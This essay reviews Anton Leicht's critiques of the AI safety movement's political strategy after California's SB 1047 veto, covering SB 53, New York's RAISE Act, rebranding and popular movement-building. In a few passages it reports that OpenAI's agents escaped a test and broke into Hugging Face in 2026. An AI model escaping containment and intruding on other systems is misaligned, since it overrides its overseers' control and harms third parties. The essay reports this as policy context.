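# Anton Leicht's critiques of the AI safety movement's political strategy after SB 1047

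## What did Leicht think the SB 1047 veto had changed, and was he right?

Anton Leicht writes about the politics of AI policy on his Substack, *Threading the Needle*. According to his Roots of Progress Institute profile, he lives in Berlin and studied philosophy before working in German politics, lobbying and AI policy. By 2026, when 80,000 Hours interviewed him for its podcast, he was also a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign-policy think tank. Since autumn 2024 he has written a series of essays on the political strategy of AI safety advocates, who want policy against catastrophic risks from frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day). The series starts from the defeat of SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

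### The bill and the veto

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. As passed, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million. Policy people call a cutoff based on the amount of computation used in training a compute threshold.

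Before training such a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down fully, and write a safety protocol. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The bill would have barred release if that risk was unreasonable. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026, and developers would have had to report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours. For a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could have sought up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30 percent for a repeat violation.

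Astral Codex Ten, a blog sympathetic to the safety movement, published the supporters' account of the fight. The Center for AI Safety, the youth group Encode Justice and the progressive nonprofit Economic Security Project Action sponsored the bill. Elon Musk and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA endorsed it, and the AI developer Anthropic came to support it after amendments. OpenAI, Google, Meta, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, opposed it. It still passed the Assembly by 49 to 15 and the Senate by 29 to 9, and a poll jointly worded by both sides found Californians in favour by 62 to 25.

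In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected to the bill's threshold. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might turn out just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill took no account of whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, and he wanted rules based on evidence about how capabilities were developing. But he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before regulating, and he promised to work with the legislature on an alternative.

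Few of the bill's supporters believed Newsom's explanation for the veto. Astral Codex Ten pointed out that the bill's opponents had feared rules on small models and had demanded guarantees against them, so there was no constituency for a law that covered smaller models. The blog suspected the influence of Newsom's wealthy allies, above all the investor Ron Conway. In KQED's *California Blinks*, Thad Kousser, a political scientist at UC San Diego, gave a more ordinary explanation. He said that politicians who could not judge the technical claims heard many people in the industry predict that the bill would do harm, and a veto looked like the cautious choice.

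### Four kinds of damage

Two days after the veto, Leicht discussed in *AI Safety Politics after the SB-1047 Veto* how policymakers elsewhere would interpret the decision. He expected problems in four areas.

Governments that would rather not regulate could now point to California and argue that if a state with such a commanding lead in AI worries about the cost of safety rules, a region trying to catch up can afford them even less. They could also cite California's reputation abroad as left-wing, fond of regulation and unusually well informed about AI. A safety bill's failure there gives a minister who knows less about the subject some reason to doubt the bill. Leicht thought advocates had made this worse by insisting on how little SB 1047 required. If even a minimal bill could not become law in California, outsiders might conclude that the case for safety policy was weak.

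Leicht worried about enforcement because many AI companies are in California. Anyone who wanted to stop an illegal training run or shut down a dangerous model would often have to do it there, and the state's governor had just vetoed a fairly mild law. A foreign sceptic could therefore ask why other countries should pass rules that California won't help to enforce. Leicht thought the veto was a worse outcome than either a signed bill or no bill at all. Had Newsom signed, advocates could have cited a firm commitment and a new state board ready to cooperate, and without a bill California's attitude would at least have stayed ambiguous.

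Leicht allowed that Newsom's stated reasons for objecting to compute thresholds might be just convenient messaging, but something had made the governor think this criticism would be well received. Defenders of thresholds tend to concede that they are crude and reply that nobody has a better measure. Leicht saw that this reply is useless against opponents who would be content with no law at all, since they don't have to propose an alternative. He still expected the next safety bills to contain compute thresholds, and he expected their opponents to quote Newsom.

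Leicht's last claim was that the fight over SB 1047 had polarised the debate about AI safety law. Before the bill, advocates could present such law as a common-sense precaution that would do no harm if the risks turned out not to be real. That argument had a chance even with British and German conservatives and some Republican senators. Afterwards, a politician who took up the cause could expect opposition from industry, open-source advocates and sceptical academics. Leicht granted that signing the bill would have been just as polarising, but the veto left advocates with the polarisation and no law.

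The safety coalition had been in place before the bill, while its opponents were still organising during the fight. Leicht concluded that "this was the easiest that AI safety policy was ever going to get", because next time the opponents would be ready from the first draft. But he denied that the essay was an indictment of the strategy behind SB 1047, since a campaign can fail without having been a mistake from the start. He did not criticise the strategy itself until February 2025.

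### Other readings from the same weeks

Dean Ball welcomed the veto the next day in *What Comes After SB 1047?*, an issue of his policy newsletter, Hyperdimensional. He thought the bill had tried to do too much at once. He noted that almost the whole debate had been about liability, and that hardly anyone had discussed a provision that would have required data-centre operators to check their customers' identities.

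Like Leicht, Ball expected the coalitions to shift, but he focused on the bill's supporters. Some of them were musing about a broad front with unions, actors and disinformation campaigners. Encode Justice had already recruited more than a hundred SAG-AFTRA members, some of whom dismissed catastrophic risk and backed the bill because they disliked AI. Ball thought such an alliance could well succeed, but he objected that it would turn a pro-science, techno-optimist movement into one more anti-technology cause. He proposed breaking SB 1047 into smaller parts and trying audits, whistleblower protection or transparency one at a time. Astral Codex Ten was less troubled by the idea of a broad alliance. Socialist magazines had covered the bill with surprising sympathy, and the blog guessed that the left had now seen safety advocates stand up to big technology companies and might accept them as allies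 of convenience.

Kohler and Klaus (2024) took a calmer view in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, written for Carnegie's California programme. They urged opponents to say how likely and how severe they thought the harms were, and proponents to say how far they would burden or curtail development. They wanted to keep the bill's basic design, in which companies set their own safety practices above a mandatory floor. They noted that tort law already requires developers to take reasonable care, so the bill would have clarified a duty more than created one. They also saw merit in its audits and yearly compliance statements, which had drawn less attention.

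Kohler and Klaus thought pragmatic advocates could make progress by adjusting a bill's text, but Leicht thought opponents would fight it however it was written. Within fifteen months, two states had tested this.

### What California and New York passed

Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) is mainly a transparency law. Large developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and send summaries of any risk assessments of models they use internally to the state. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

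New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul then proposed replacing its text with the wording of California's weaker law, SB 53, and legislators negotiated some of their provisions back, according to City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025 and the final amended version on 27 March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeats much of SB 53 but sets a shorter reporting deadline and creates an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services, funded by large developers.

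| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York, final) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Money test | Training cost above $100 million | Revenue above $500 million for the main duties | Revenue above $500 million for the main duties |
| Ban on release at unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No |
| Shutdown capability | Required | Not required | Not required |
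| Yearly outside audit | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Highest penalty | 10% of training compute cost, 30% for a repeat | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

Leicht's claim about compute thresholds held up worst. He was right that the next bills would use them, but the veto had not discredited them. Newsom, who had attacked the threshold in 2024, signed SB 53 with the same number in it a year later. Opponents even helped to entrench it. A California State Assembly committee analysis lists the exclusion of models below the compute threshold among the changes that legislators made to SB 53 to meet opposition concerns. The law addresses Newsom's worry about small models only through a legislative finding that they may need a separate law in future and a yearly review of the definitions. Astral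 Codex Ten was right that a high threshold reassures everybody who falls under it. The test for which companies carry the main duties did change, and is now based on revenue instead of spending on training.

Leicht's doubt about enforcement also looks weaker now, though there is less evidence on this point. SB 53 gives California's attorney general the sole power to seek its penalties. On 16 November 2026 the office sued OpenAI, alleging in a press release, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), that the company had misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. A state unwilling to act against its own developers would be unlikely to bring that suit. But Leicht was asking whether California would help others halt a training run or switch off a model, which is more demanding, and neither SB 53 nor a three-week-old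 lawsuit settles that.

It is hard to tell whether the veto gave cover to reluctant governments, because nobody can observe the laws that other countries would have passed had Newsom signed SB 1047. In the United States, the simple version of the claim was wrong. California passed SB 53 within a year, and Newsom offered it as a blueprint for other states, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports. A subtler version is more plausible, because Hochul did use California's law as cover for weakening the stricter bill that New York's legislature had passed. Had Newsom signed SB 1047, she would have had a much stricter model to copy.

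Leicht was most nearly right about polarisation. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened SB 53 before it passed. In New York, the State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), a press release from one of the RAISE Act's two sponsors, complained that millions had been spent on lobbying against the act. The other sponsor, Alex Bores, was running for Congress and became the first named target of Leading the Future, a super-PAC (a committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates). The Tech Oversight Project (2025), which campaigns against the big technology companies, names Marc Andreessen of Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as the super-PAC's backers. The White House also issued an executive order against such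 state laws eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, according to *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (Levi, Cruz Melendez and colleagues, 2026).

However, the industry was less united than Leicht had described. Tech:NYC (2025), a trade group, praised Hochul for bringing the RAISE Act into line with California's law. OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support for the act while asking for a federal law, according to the news report *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety*. Meanwhile, OpenAI's president was funding a campaign against the man who had co-written the act.

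Leicht's prediction that no later fight would be as easy was wrong if judged by whether bills become law, since two did within fifteen months. It has held so far for what those laws require, because nobody has yet enacted the parts of SB 1047 that could have stopped a model's release. The laws that passed were close to the transparency and whistleblower provisions that Ball had suggested splitting off. The penalties were also smaller. For a model that cost $100 million to train, SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of $10 million for a first harmful violation, ten times the maximum in SB 53.

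Another flaw in Leicht's reasoning was that he considered the opposition's growing strength but not the chance that events would change opponents' positions. In August 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI wanted a tougher version of SB 53, a law it had opposed, after its models escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Under SB 53, loss of control over a model counts as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. SB 1047 had no such condition and counted any unrequested autonomous behaviour that demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm.

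## Why did he say the 2023 strategy had stopped working?

Leicht's essay on the veto dealt with one defeat, but *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* (17 February 2025) argued that the strategy behind the safety movement's early successes, which he calls the 2023 playbook, was obsolete. Under that playbook, independent experts would meet powerful politicians who knew little about AI, explain the technology and warn of its risks. Politicians who formed their first impression of AI this way were likely to take the risks seriously.

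### What the first briefings achieved

His main example is Rishi Sunak, Britain's prime minister in 2023. TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) describes a Downing Street meeting in May 2023 where Sunak asked the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic why they had signed a declaration that AI was as risky as pandemics or nuclear war. All three agreed to give his government access to their latest models before release, so that a task force of officials could test them for dangers.

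In November, Sunak hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Attending countries agreed on the need for joint action on frontier AI safety, according to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). The next day the government turned the task force into a permanent AI Safety Institute, as it announced in *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. The institute had £100 million of public money, about ten times the budget of its American counterpart, and had tested 16 models by January 2025.

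TIME's account doesn't quite fit Leicht's description. Sunak raised the risks himself, and the people he asked ran the companies whose models he wanted to test, so they were hardly independent. The government also asked for the models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) but dropped the request after the companies resisted. The institute often keeps its results private and does not disclose whether companies have acted on them. The briefings got a prime minister's attention and led to a respected testing body, but they gave Britain little power over the developers.

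Leicht first assessed this period in a 2024 article for Tech Policy Press, *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*. He thought that the release of ChatGPT had created an opening for policy, but that advocates had tried to get more through than it allowed. SB 1047 had failed, President Biden's executive order on AI was in danger, and the EU had used up a lot of goodwill in passing its AI Act.

Leicht argued that the strategy stopped working partly because advocates wanted to regulate dangers that did not exist yet. Such rules impose paperwork immediately without noticeably improving anyone's life in the near term. To justify them, advocates had to describe vivid scenarios. They usually included caveats in writing, but politicians remembered only the scenarios. In Leicht's example, AI-assisted pathogen design, some decision-makers left briefings more alarmed than the evidence warranted. When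 later evidence pointed to limited risk from current models, the advocates who had stressed the danger lost credibility.

He would have spent the period building up the safety institutes, which had gathered expertise without provoking much organised opposition. But he did not condemn the early push, and wrote that if 2023 was the only chance to pass binding rules, advocates should have pushed harder. His case for patience assumed that AI risks would grow gradually enough to give some warning. By February he was less sure, and wrote that the first serious accident might already be a catastrophe.

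### Informed politicians and partisan experts

In the February essay, Leicht gave two reasons why the briefings no longer worked. One was that politicians had stopped feeling ignorant about AI. In 2023 they readily admitted that they needed help, and an expert who could explain AI had some room to promote a policy agenda too. By 2025 they knew more, though less than they thought, and they saw experts as just more lobbyists.

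The other reason was that the experts had acquired reputations. In 2023 an advocate could talk to a conservative about national security and to a liberal about reining in big technology companies. By 2025, Republicans associated AI safety with Biden, and a staffer could find out with one search which side an expert had taken on SB 1047.

Some of this suspicion about the experts' neutrality is older than the California bill and arose while the strategy was still succeeding. By October 2023, Politico had reported that Open Philanthropy, a funder with billionaire backers and ties to OpenAI and Anthropic, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks (cited in Lazzaro, 2023).

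A reader commenting on the February essay compared the experts with the scientists who campaigned for a nuclear test ban in the 1950s. According to the history the reader quoted, those scientists had to accept nuclear deterrence before anyone in government would listen to them. Relying on expertise then hurt them, because equally qualified scientists such as Edward Teller disputed their claims before Congress, and the public came to see them as less objective. The comparison suggests that expert advocacy becomes less effective once it faces credentialed opponents, even if nobody involved is identified with a party.

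In *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation*, the AI Now Institute, a critic of the big technology companies, describes the consensus of 2023 as superficial. Leicht largely leaves out this explanation. Within fifteen months of telling Congress that regulation was essential, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was lobbying against a minor safety provision. If the consensus was superficial, the briefings worked partly because the industry was not yet contradicting them.

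The head of the think tank CeSIA disputes that the time for first briefings is over. In *The current bottleneck is political will* (2026), he argues that most of the people who organise AI summits or work on AI at the UN, the OECD and the European Commission have never had a conversation about catastrophic risk. By his count, 40 members of the US Congress, about 7 percent, had publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control. He admits that he has an interest in the answer, because his organisation gives such briefings. Leicht had also limited his claim to the major AI jurisdictions, so it could be true even if many officials elsewhere are uninformed. But the US is the most important of those jurisdictions, and 7 percent of its Congress is a low figure.

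The same author's experience supports Leicht's point about trust. In 2026, Anthropic said its model Mythos was too dangerous for general release because of its hacking abilities. Officials the author met afterwards asked whether this was just hype, and most remained suspicious of the company.

### Three missing sources of leverage

Experts who can no longer rely on informing politicians need another way to get them to put safety ahead of competing concerns. Leicht considered public opinion, the parties and quiet bipartisan lawmaking, and he thought the movement was weak in all three.

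AI safety polls well, but few people name it when pollsters ask which issues matter most to them. Its opponents could tie their position to things voters already cared about, such as growth, less bureaucracy and American supremacy. Leicht traced this weakness to a choice by the effective altruism movement, from which much of AI safety grew, to persuade elites rather than the general public.

Later polling fits this description. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites a Gallup poll from October 2025 in which 80 percent of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed, while the federal government kept removing barriers for the industry. In July 2026 the head of CeSIA still found that voters ranked AI far below inflation or health care as a priority, though it was climbing fast. Leicht also came to oppose the obvious remedy of building a popular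 movement.

One reader thought the subject itself was the problem, arguing that avoiding death from AI is about the least attractive cause a politician could take up. He said most people respond to it as they do to climate change, by agreeing that somebody should do something. Another reader replied that this might well be true, but that survival was still what he cared about. His reply shows how hard it would be for advocates to follow Leicht's advice and change their agenda, because many of them joined the movement for the one demand that has little political appeal.

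A cause without voters can still succeed if a major party adopts it, because that party will eventually govern. Leicht thought Republicans punished AI safety because they saw it as a Democratic project, while Democrats did not care enough to enact its policies when they won. When Vice President JD Vance told the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that he had not come to talk about AI safety, Leicht noticed hardly any Democratic protest.

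The remaining route was what political writers call "Secret Congress", in which bipartisan bills pass because few people are paying attention. It works for measures with minor drawbacks. If the drawbacks are large, one side has a reason to publicize the bill and campaign against it. Leicht judged many safety demands unsuited to this route, less because of what they would cost in money than because a Republican who backed them would seem to be betraying deregulation and the race with China. Even measures with minor drawbacks can stall. The head of CeSIA gives the example of mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders, which the Trump administration's AI Action Plan mentioned but which was still not in force a year later.

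### Changing the name

Leicht expected advocates to respond to all this by renaming their cause "AI security". He compared a rebranded advocate to the biblical Saul, who became the apostle Paul. If the head of AI security asks Congress to limit open-source models and warns of losing control over AI, people will soon notice that he said the same things last year as head of AI safety. They will want to know what has changed, and the appeal of the word "security" to Republicans won't be an adequate answer. Leicht argued that a new name can advertise a change of agenda only after the agenda has changed. He wanted advocates to say which of their 2023 demands they would give up, and he saw very little discussion of that.

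Three days before the essay appeared, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In the government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said the institute's work "won't change". That sounds as if only the name changed, but the remit did too. In 2023 it had ranged from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI. In 2025 the government ruled out work on bias and freedom of speech and added a team on criminal misuse.

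The United States followed in June, when the Department of Commerce turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (*Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). The center kept voluntary testing for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and took on the task of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a statement for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie welcomed the survival of the core mission, while Carvao (2025) saw a shift from reducing long-term risk to speed and competition.

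Both institutes kept much of their testing after they were renamed, so renaming was less futile than Leicht's example suggests. But in each case a government was reshaping its own agency, and it changed the agency's priorities along with the name, much as Leicht had said it would need to. An advocacy group that rebrands to win Republican support has no such authority.

*The Real Sycophancy Problem*, published three months later, describes how organisations that had spent years asking Democrats for regulation began to call their projects "America First" after Donald Trump's re-election. Leicht thought Republican officials could see through this, especially as few people in the young field knew the party well. He also thought it could alienate Democrats, who were looking for a technology policy of their own and might be back in power by 2029. He added that advocates' talk of winning the AI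 race had helped the Trump administration justify scrapping Biden's limits on chip exports, which most advocates had wanted to keep.

He advised groups with no natural fit with Republicans to work with Democrats or to keep their reputation for independent expertise. This advice is hard to reconcile with his February essay, which declared that the role of neutral expert was finished. By May he seems to have thought that such a reputation was worth less than in 2023 but more than a failed attempt to align with Republicans.

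### Poisoned wins

Leicht also warned against victories that would hurt the movement later. He named three temptations: pressing for the strictest enforcement of existing agreements and laws, backing state bills or preparing another fight like SB 1047, and joining workers against automation or environmentalists against data centres. Any of these might produce a success to show funders. But the movement would then share the blame for everything unpopular in the bill or in its allies' programme, and opponents would use that against it in the next big fight. Leicht saw little to gain, since he doubted that a law in Texas would affect how the most advanced AI turned out. He suggested that advocates might even distance themselves from such laws.

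California and New York have since passed SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which is some evidence against this advice. Leicht had imagined headlines about a sprawling state law that "sent three start-ups packing", but both acts exempt start-ups from their main duties, so such headlines would be hard to justify. The backlash from the industry and the White House fits his warning better, though nobody can tell whether Washington would have been more receptive to the movement if it had stayed out of the states.

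Leicht was closer to the truth about how much advocates could win, because both laws are much weaker than SB 1047, the fight he had specifically warned against repeating. The two laws are therefore evidence against avoiding the states altogether, but much weaker evidence against avoiding another bill as demanding as SB 1047. His reasoning also has a gap, because he wanted advocates to put saving their political capital ahead of almost everything else but did not say in the February essay which fight they should save it for. He left his own proposals to a sequel a week later.

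Leicht had discussed the alliance with workers at more length in *AI Policy & Labor Politics*, a week before the February essay. He expected jobs to crowd out other AI issues, because voters notice unemployment and politicians are used to promising to prevent it. He described the risks of three options for safety advocates without choosing one. If they sided with threatened workers, as they had with the actors' union over SB 1047, they could lose the technology-minded wing of the Trump administration. If they sided with the companies, they could suffer in any backlash against automation. If they stayed out, politicians might ignore them, and a single organisation that took sides could compromise the rest.

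Sterri and Skjelbred, writing in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, side with workers and argue that workers' movements may offer the best route to human survival. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders to halt data centre construction shows what such a coalition might ask for. According to a summary that a commenter posted under *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*, the bill would ban exports of advanced AI chips to countries without laws that protect workers and the environment and guard humanity against existential risk. Safety advocates would gain an ally who names their main concern in a bill, but they would also have to defend the rest of it, which is the drawback Leicht had in mind.

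### Waiting for a shock

Advocates who accept that their proposals cannot pass today often say that an AI disaster will change that. Leicht disputed this in *Against Wake-Up Calls* in March 2025. He argued that good safeguards might stop amateurs and leave only determined attackers, so the first visible harm would be enormous. Near-misses rarely make national headlines, and jobs may disappear too slowly to cause alarm. Even a real shock can fail to affect AI policy. A cyberattack carried out with AI help looks much like any other, and the public may have lost interest by the time investigators trace a pathogen to an AI model. If the shock came from deepfakes or unemployment, politicians would turn to unions and to experts outside the safety movement.

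He therefore wanted better ways to trace harms to AI, and closer ties with unions and AI ethicists, whom safety groups had neglected. A month earlier, in February, he had warned against coalitions over jobs because opponents would hold the movement responsible for its allies. Leicht does not distinguish lasting relationships from joint campaigns for quick legislation, which could reconcile the two essays, and opponents can make that attack in both cases. By June 2025, in *AI & Jobs*, he was calling job disruption one of the few starting points for consequential AI policy.

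Advocates had been waiting for an event like the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. Luciana Berger, who leads a campaign in the House of Lords to have superintelligence recognised as a security threat, told Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, that she could not believe how far down she had to scroll to find news of it. By then, more than 125 British lawmakers supported her campaign, and members of both parties in Congress had just introduced an AI Kill Switch Act. OpenAI itself asked California for a stronger law. The incident moved some of the people who mattered, but it caused less public alarm than a wake-up call is supposed to cause.

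Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, puts more weight on such moments. In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, she recommends drafting rules that have no chance today, so that they are ready if an incident or a striking new capability raises political interest. Until then, she says, advocates should keep making the case for safety and propose measures that also serve a government's other aims, such as preparing for attacks on critical infrastructure. She insists that the other aim must be genuine, which is close to Leicht's objection to Paulus.

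Leicht agreed that advocates should prepare for shocks and objected only to relying on them. Whittlestone's plan largely meets that objection, because advocates lose little by writing the drafts if no shock arrives, and their other work continues regardless. The plan does less to address his worry that politicians will fail to connect the shock with AI, or will use someone else's draft.

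## Why did he oppose a popular AI safety movement, and what did critics answer?

By late summer 2025, several groups were trying to build the voter support that Leicht had said AI safety lacked. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute were about to publish *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers. The protest group PauseAI was gaining press coverage and support. MATS, a training programme for careers in AI safety, had begun to steer people towards movement-building.

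On 3 September 2025, in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht urged funders and established organisations to keep well away from efforts to build a popular AI safety movement, by which he meant an organised constituency that can reward or punish politicians at elections. Arguments about losing control of AI have never had mass appeal, so he expected organisers to recruit people worried about jobs, the environment, inequality or big technology companies. He thought the resulting movement would probably do more harm than good.

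### Demands that keep changing

Leicht argued that people join a movement for a specific demand and judge its success by that demand. If the leaders change it, members feel betrayed and start fighting each other. But useful AI safety policy keeps changing, as he had argued in *A Moving Target* in July 2025. The right rules depend, for example, on how good Chinese models are and on how much computation models use to answer questions compared with training. A movement founded to demand a pause at the level of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, or a threshold of 10^25 operations would have been stuck with an unworkable goal two years later. He thought the measures that safety groups were pursuing, such as transparency rules and whistleblower protection, were too modest to rally anyone.

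Thresholds have lasted better than this suggests, as SB 53 and the RAISE Act show, but nobody marched for those laws either.

Leicht's historical example was Brexit. The Leave campaign united people with very different grievances behind one demand, and he thought nobody could have transferred that support to another cause. He cited the poor results in the following years of UKIP, the party that had pressed for the referendum. A reader replied that much the same coalition had reassembled within a decade, under the same leader, around migration and the complaint that elites had thwarted Brexit. The reader's account of the history is more convincing, and UKIP's decline is weak evidence for Leicht's view because Nigel Farage took many of its voters to a new party.

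The reader didn't think this justified a movement, because a campaign to pause AI might also keep enlarging its goals and blaming AI elites for every failure, which rarely produces good policy. So a movement can survive a change of demands, but its new demands will be those that sustain its grievance, and policy researchers might not choose them.

David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, proposes a demand that doesn't depend on technical detail, which would give the movement the stable demand Leicht thought it lacked. In *On the political feasibility of stopping AI*, he argues that ordinary people can understand and trust "Stop AI". He says more complicated plans can fail because of one badly drafted rule, and they give somebody a degree of power over AI that the public may not want anyone to have. But a legislature would still have to define what must stop and in which countries, and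 much of the later argument over a pause was about those questions.

Leicht also thought members would not be able to tell whether they were winning. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because everyone could count the deaths. Nobody can observe a fall in the risk of extinction, and some apparent victories, such as companies keeping their most advanced models for internal use, might be counterproductive.

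Opponents of data centres have since been able to measure their progress by counting local moratoriums. Senator Bernie Sanders's office, in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), put the number of American communities with a moratorium on new data centres at more than 100. The count helps campaigners keep up morale, but it only tracks limits on construction, and it could keep rising while the models in existing data centres became more dangerous.

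### Capture by more popular causes

Leicht expected that if most members joined because of jobs or electricity bills, those concerns would take over the movement, especially in the run-up to a populist presidential election in 2028. Politicians could then satisfy a vague public wish for AI regulation with laws that did nothing about catastrophic risk.

Some people with experience of other movements share this worry. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, told Transformer in *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* that passionate but poorly informed allies would overwhelm safety advocates. He said the two sides can't agree on the facts about data centres' water use, for example. In the same article, Cathy Rogers, a researcher with Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, said climate groups with very different tactics hold together because they share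 one goal, to slow and reverse heating. She thought AI groups might find such a goal if they met regularly, but she wasn't sure they could.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) provide some experimental evidence on what would draw people into the movement. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. The themes were jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and the least compelling. The researchers weighted the answers by gender, age, region, education and 2024 presidential vote.

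Messages about jobs ranked first. Those about children also did well, and their scores varied least between wordings. Messages about existential risk ranked last overall, and last or second-last in most demographic groups, although 18- to 24-year-olds ranked them fourth.

The method only ranks messages against each other, so it can't show that talk of extinction puts people off. The test also didn't measure whether anyone later signed a petition or called a representative. Jobs was the winning theme, but people in focus groups who cared a great deal about it rarely connected it with political action, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

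Trippenbach and colleagues want to mobilise the public, and they conclude that campaigns about everyday harms would make AI matter more to voters and so create demand for rules against its gravest risks too. Their results support the idea that such campaigns would attract people, but the study did not test whether someone recruited over jobs will later support limits on frontier models, which is the step Leicht doubts. The concern that safety advocates care about most was the weakest of the six at winning people over, which, if anything, shows why other causes could easily capture the movement.

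Transformer's 2026 article *The AI safety movement needs normies* draws the opposite conclusion from similar polling. If extinction already ranks at the bottom of the public's worries about AI, people campaigning on that risk have little to lose from a coalition and may need one to get it onto the agenda at all. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told the magazine that Congress will deal with AI one way or another, and the constituencies that organise will shape what it does.

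The record so far gives McCoy some support. Sanders met Yudkowsky and Soares in Berkeley in February 2026, and a month later he announced a bill that presents a halt to data centre construction as a matter of human survival. In that case, the populist left kept extinction on its agenda. But announcing a bill is easy for a senator, and Leicht worries about which clauses remain when one passes.

### Real support that looks bought

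Leicht's most original objection was that organising the public could devalue the support AI safety already had. His example was the moratorium on state AI laws, which the Senate removed from a larger bill in July 2025 with 99 votes. In his account, Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn channelled popular hostility to the moratorium, and its supporters had no good response because the anger looked genuine.

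He argued that if safety groups had spent the previous months organising the populist right, those supporters could have traced the phone calls back to the groups' funders. A politician cares about 5,000 activists less for their votes than as a possible sign of a much larger mood, and they are a poor sign if somebody has paid to assemble them. Leicht added that senior officials in the Trump administration were already watching where safety groups got their money and dismissing much of what those groups said because of it.

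His reading of the vote is open to question. The 99 senators in the majority almost certainly included some who had liked the moratorium and gave up on it once it was losing, so the count is a poor measure of how many senators the public had persuaded. PauseAI had also campaigned against the moratorium, and Leicht says in a footnote that this did no damage only because Bannon's effort was so much larger. This complicates his argument, because it suggests an organised group can work alongside a spontaneous revolt without discrediting it, at least while the group is small.

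John Sherman, a former television producer who runs the YouTube channel AI Risk Network, objected on democratic grounds. In a comment under the essay, he asked how Leicht dared to suggest that a small group in San Francisco should decide who gets to discuss a threat to everyone's children. He also argued that mass movements need simple messages to reach large numbers of people. Leicht replied that he didn't mind people taking up the issue for themselves, but objected to organisations "incubating" such engagement as a strategy, partly because the resulting suspicion would also hurt people like Sherman. He added that if the public was as ready to act as Sherman believed, nobody needed to build a movement.

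This answers the charge that he wanted to keep the public out, but engagement is hard to distinguish from incubation. Sherman came to the subject as an outsider after reading an article by Yudkowsky, and the Center for AI Safety later hired him to run its public engagement. Organizations often hire people who prove to be good campaigners. Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK is encouraged by the British campaign against the slave trade, which also started with a small committee and later won wide popular support.

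Leicht's warning has been more accurate as a prediction about opponents. The investor Marc Andreessen has called efforts to tell the public about AI risk "propaganda" paid for with "unaccountable dark money", according to Transformer. The accusation is less effective because Leading the Future, the super-PAC that Andreessen's firm backs, claims to have raised $140 million.

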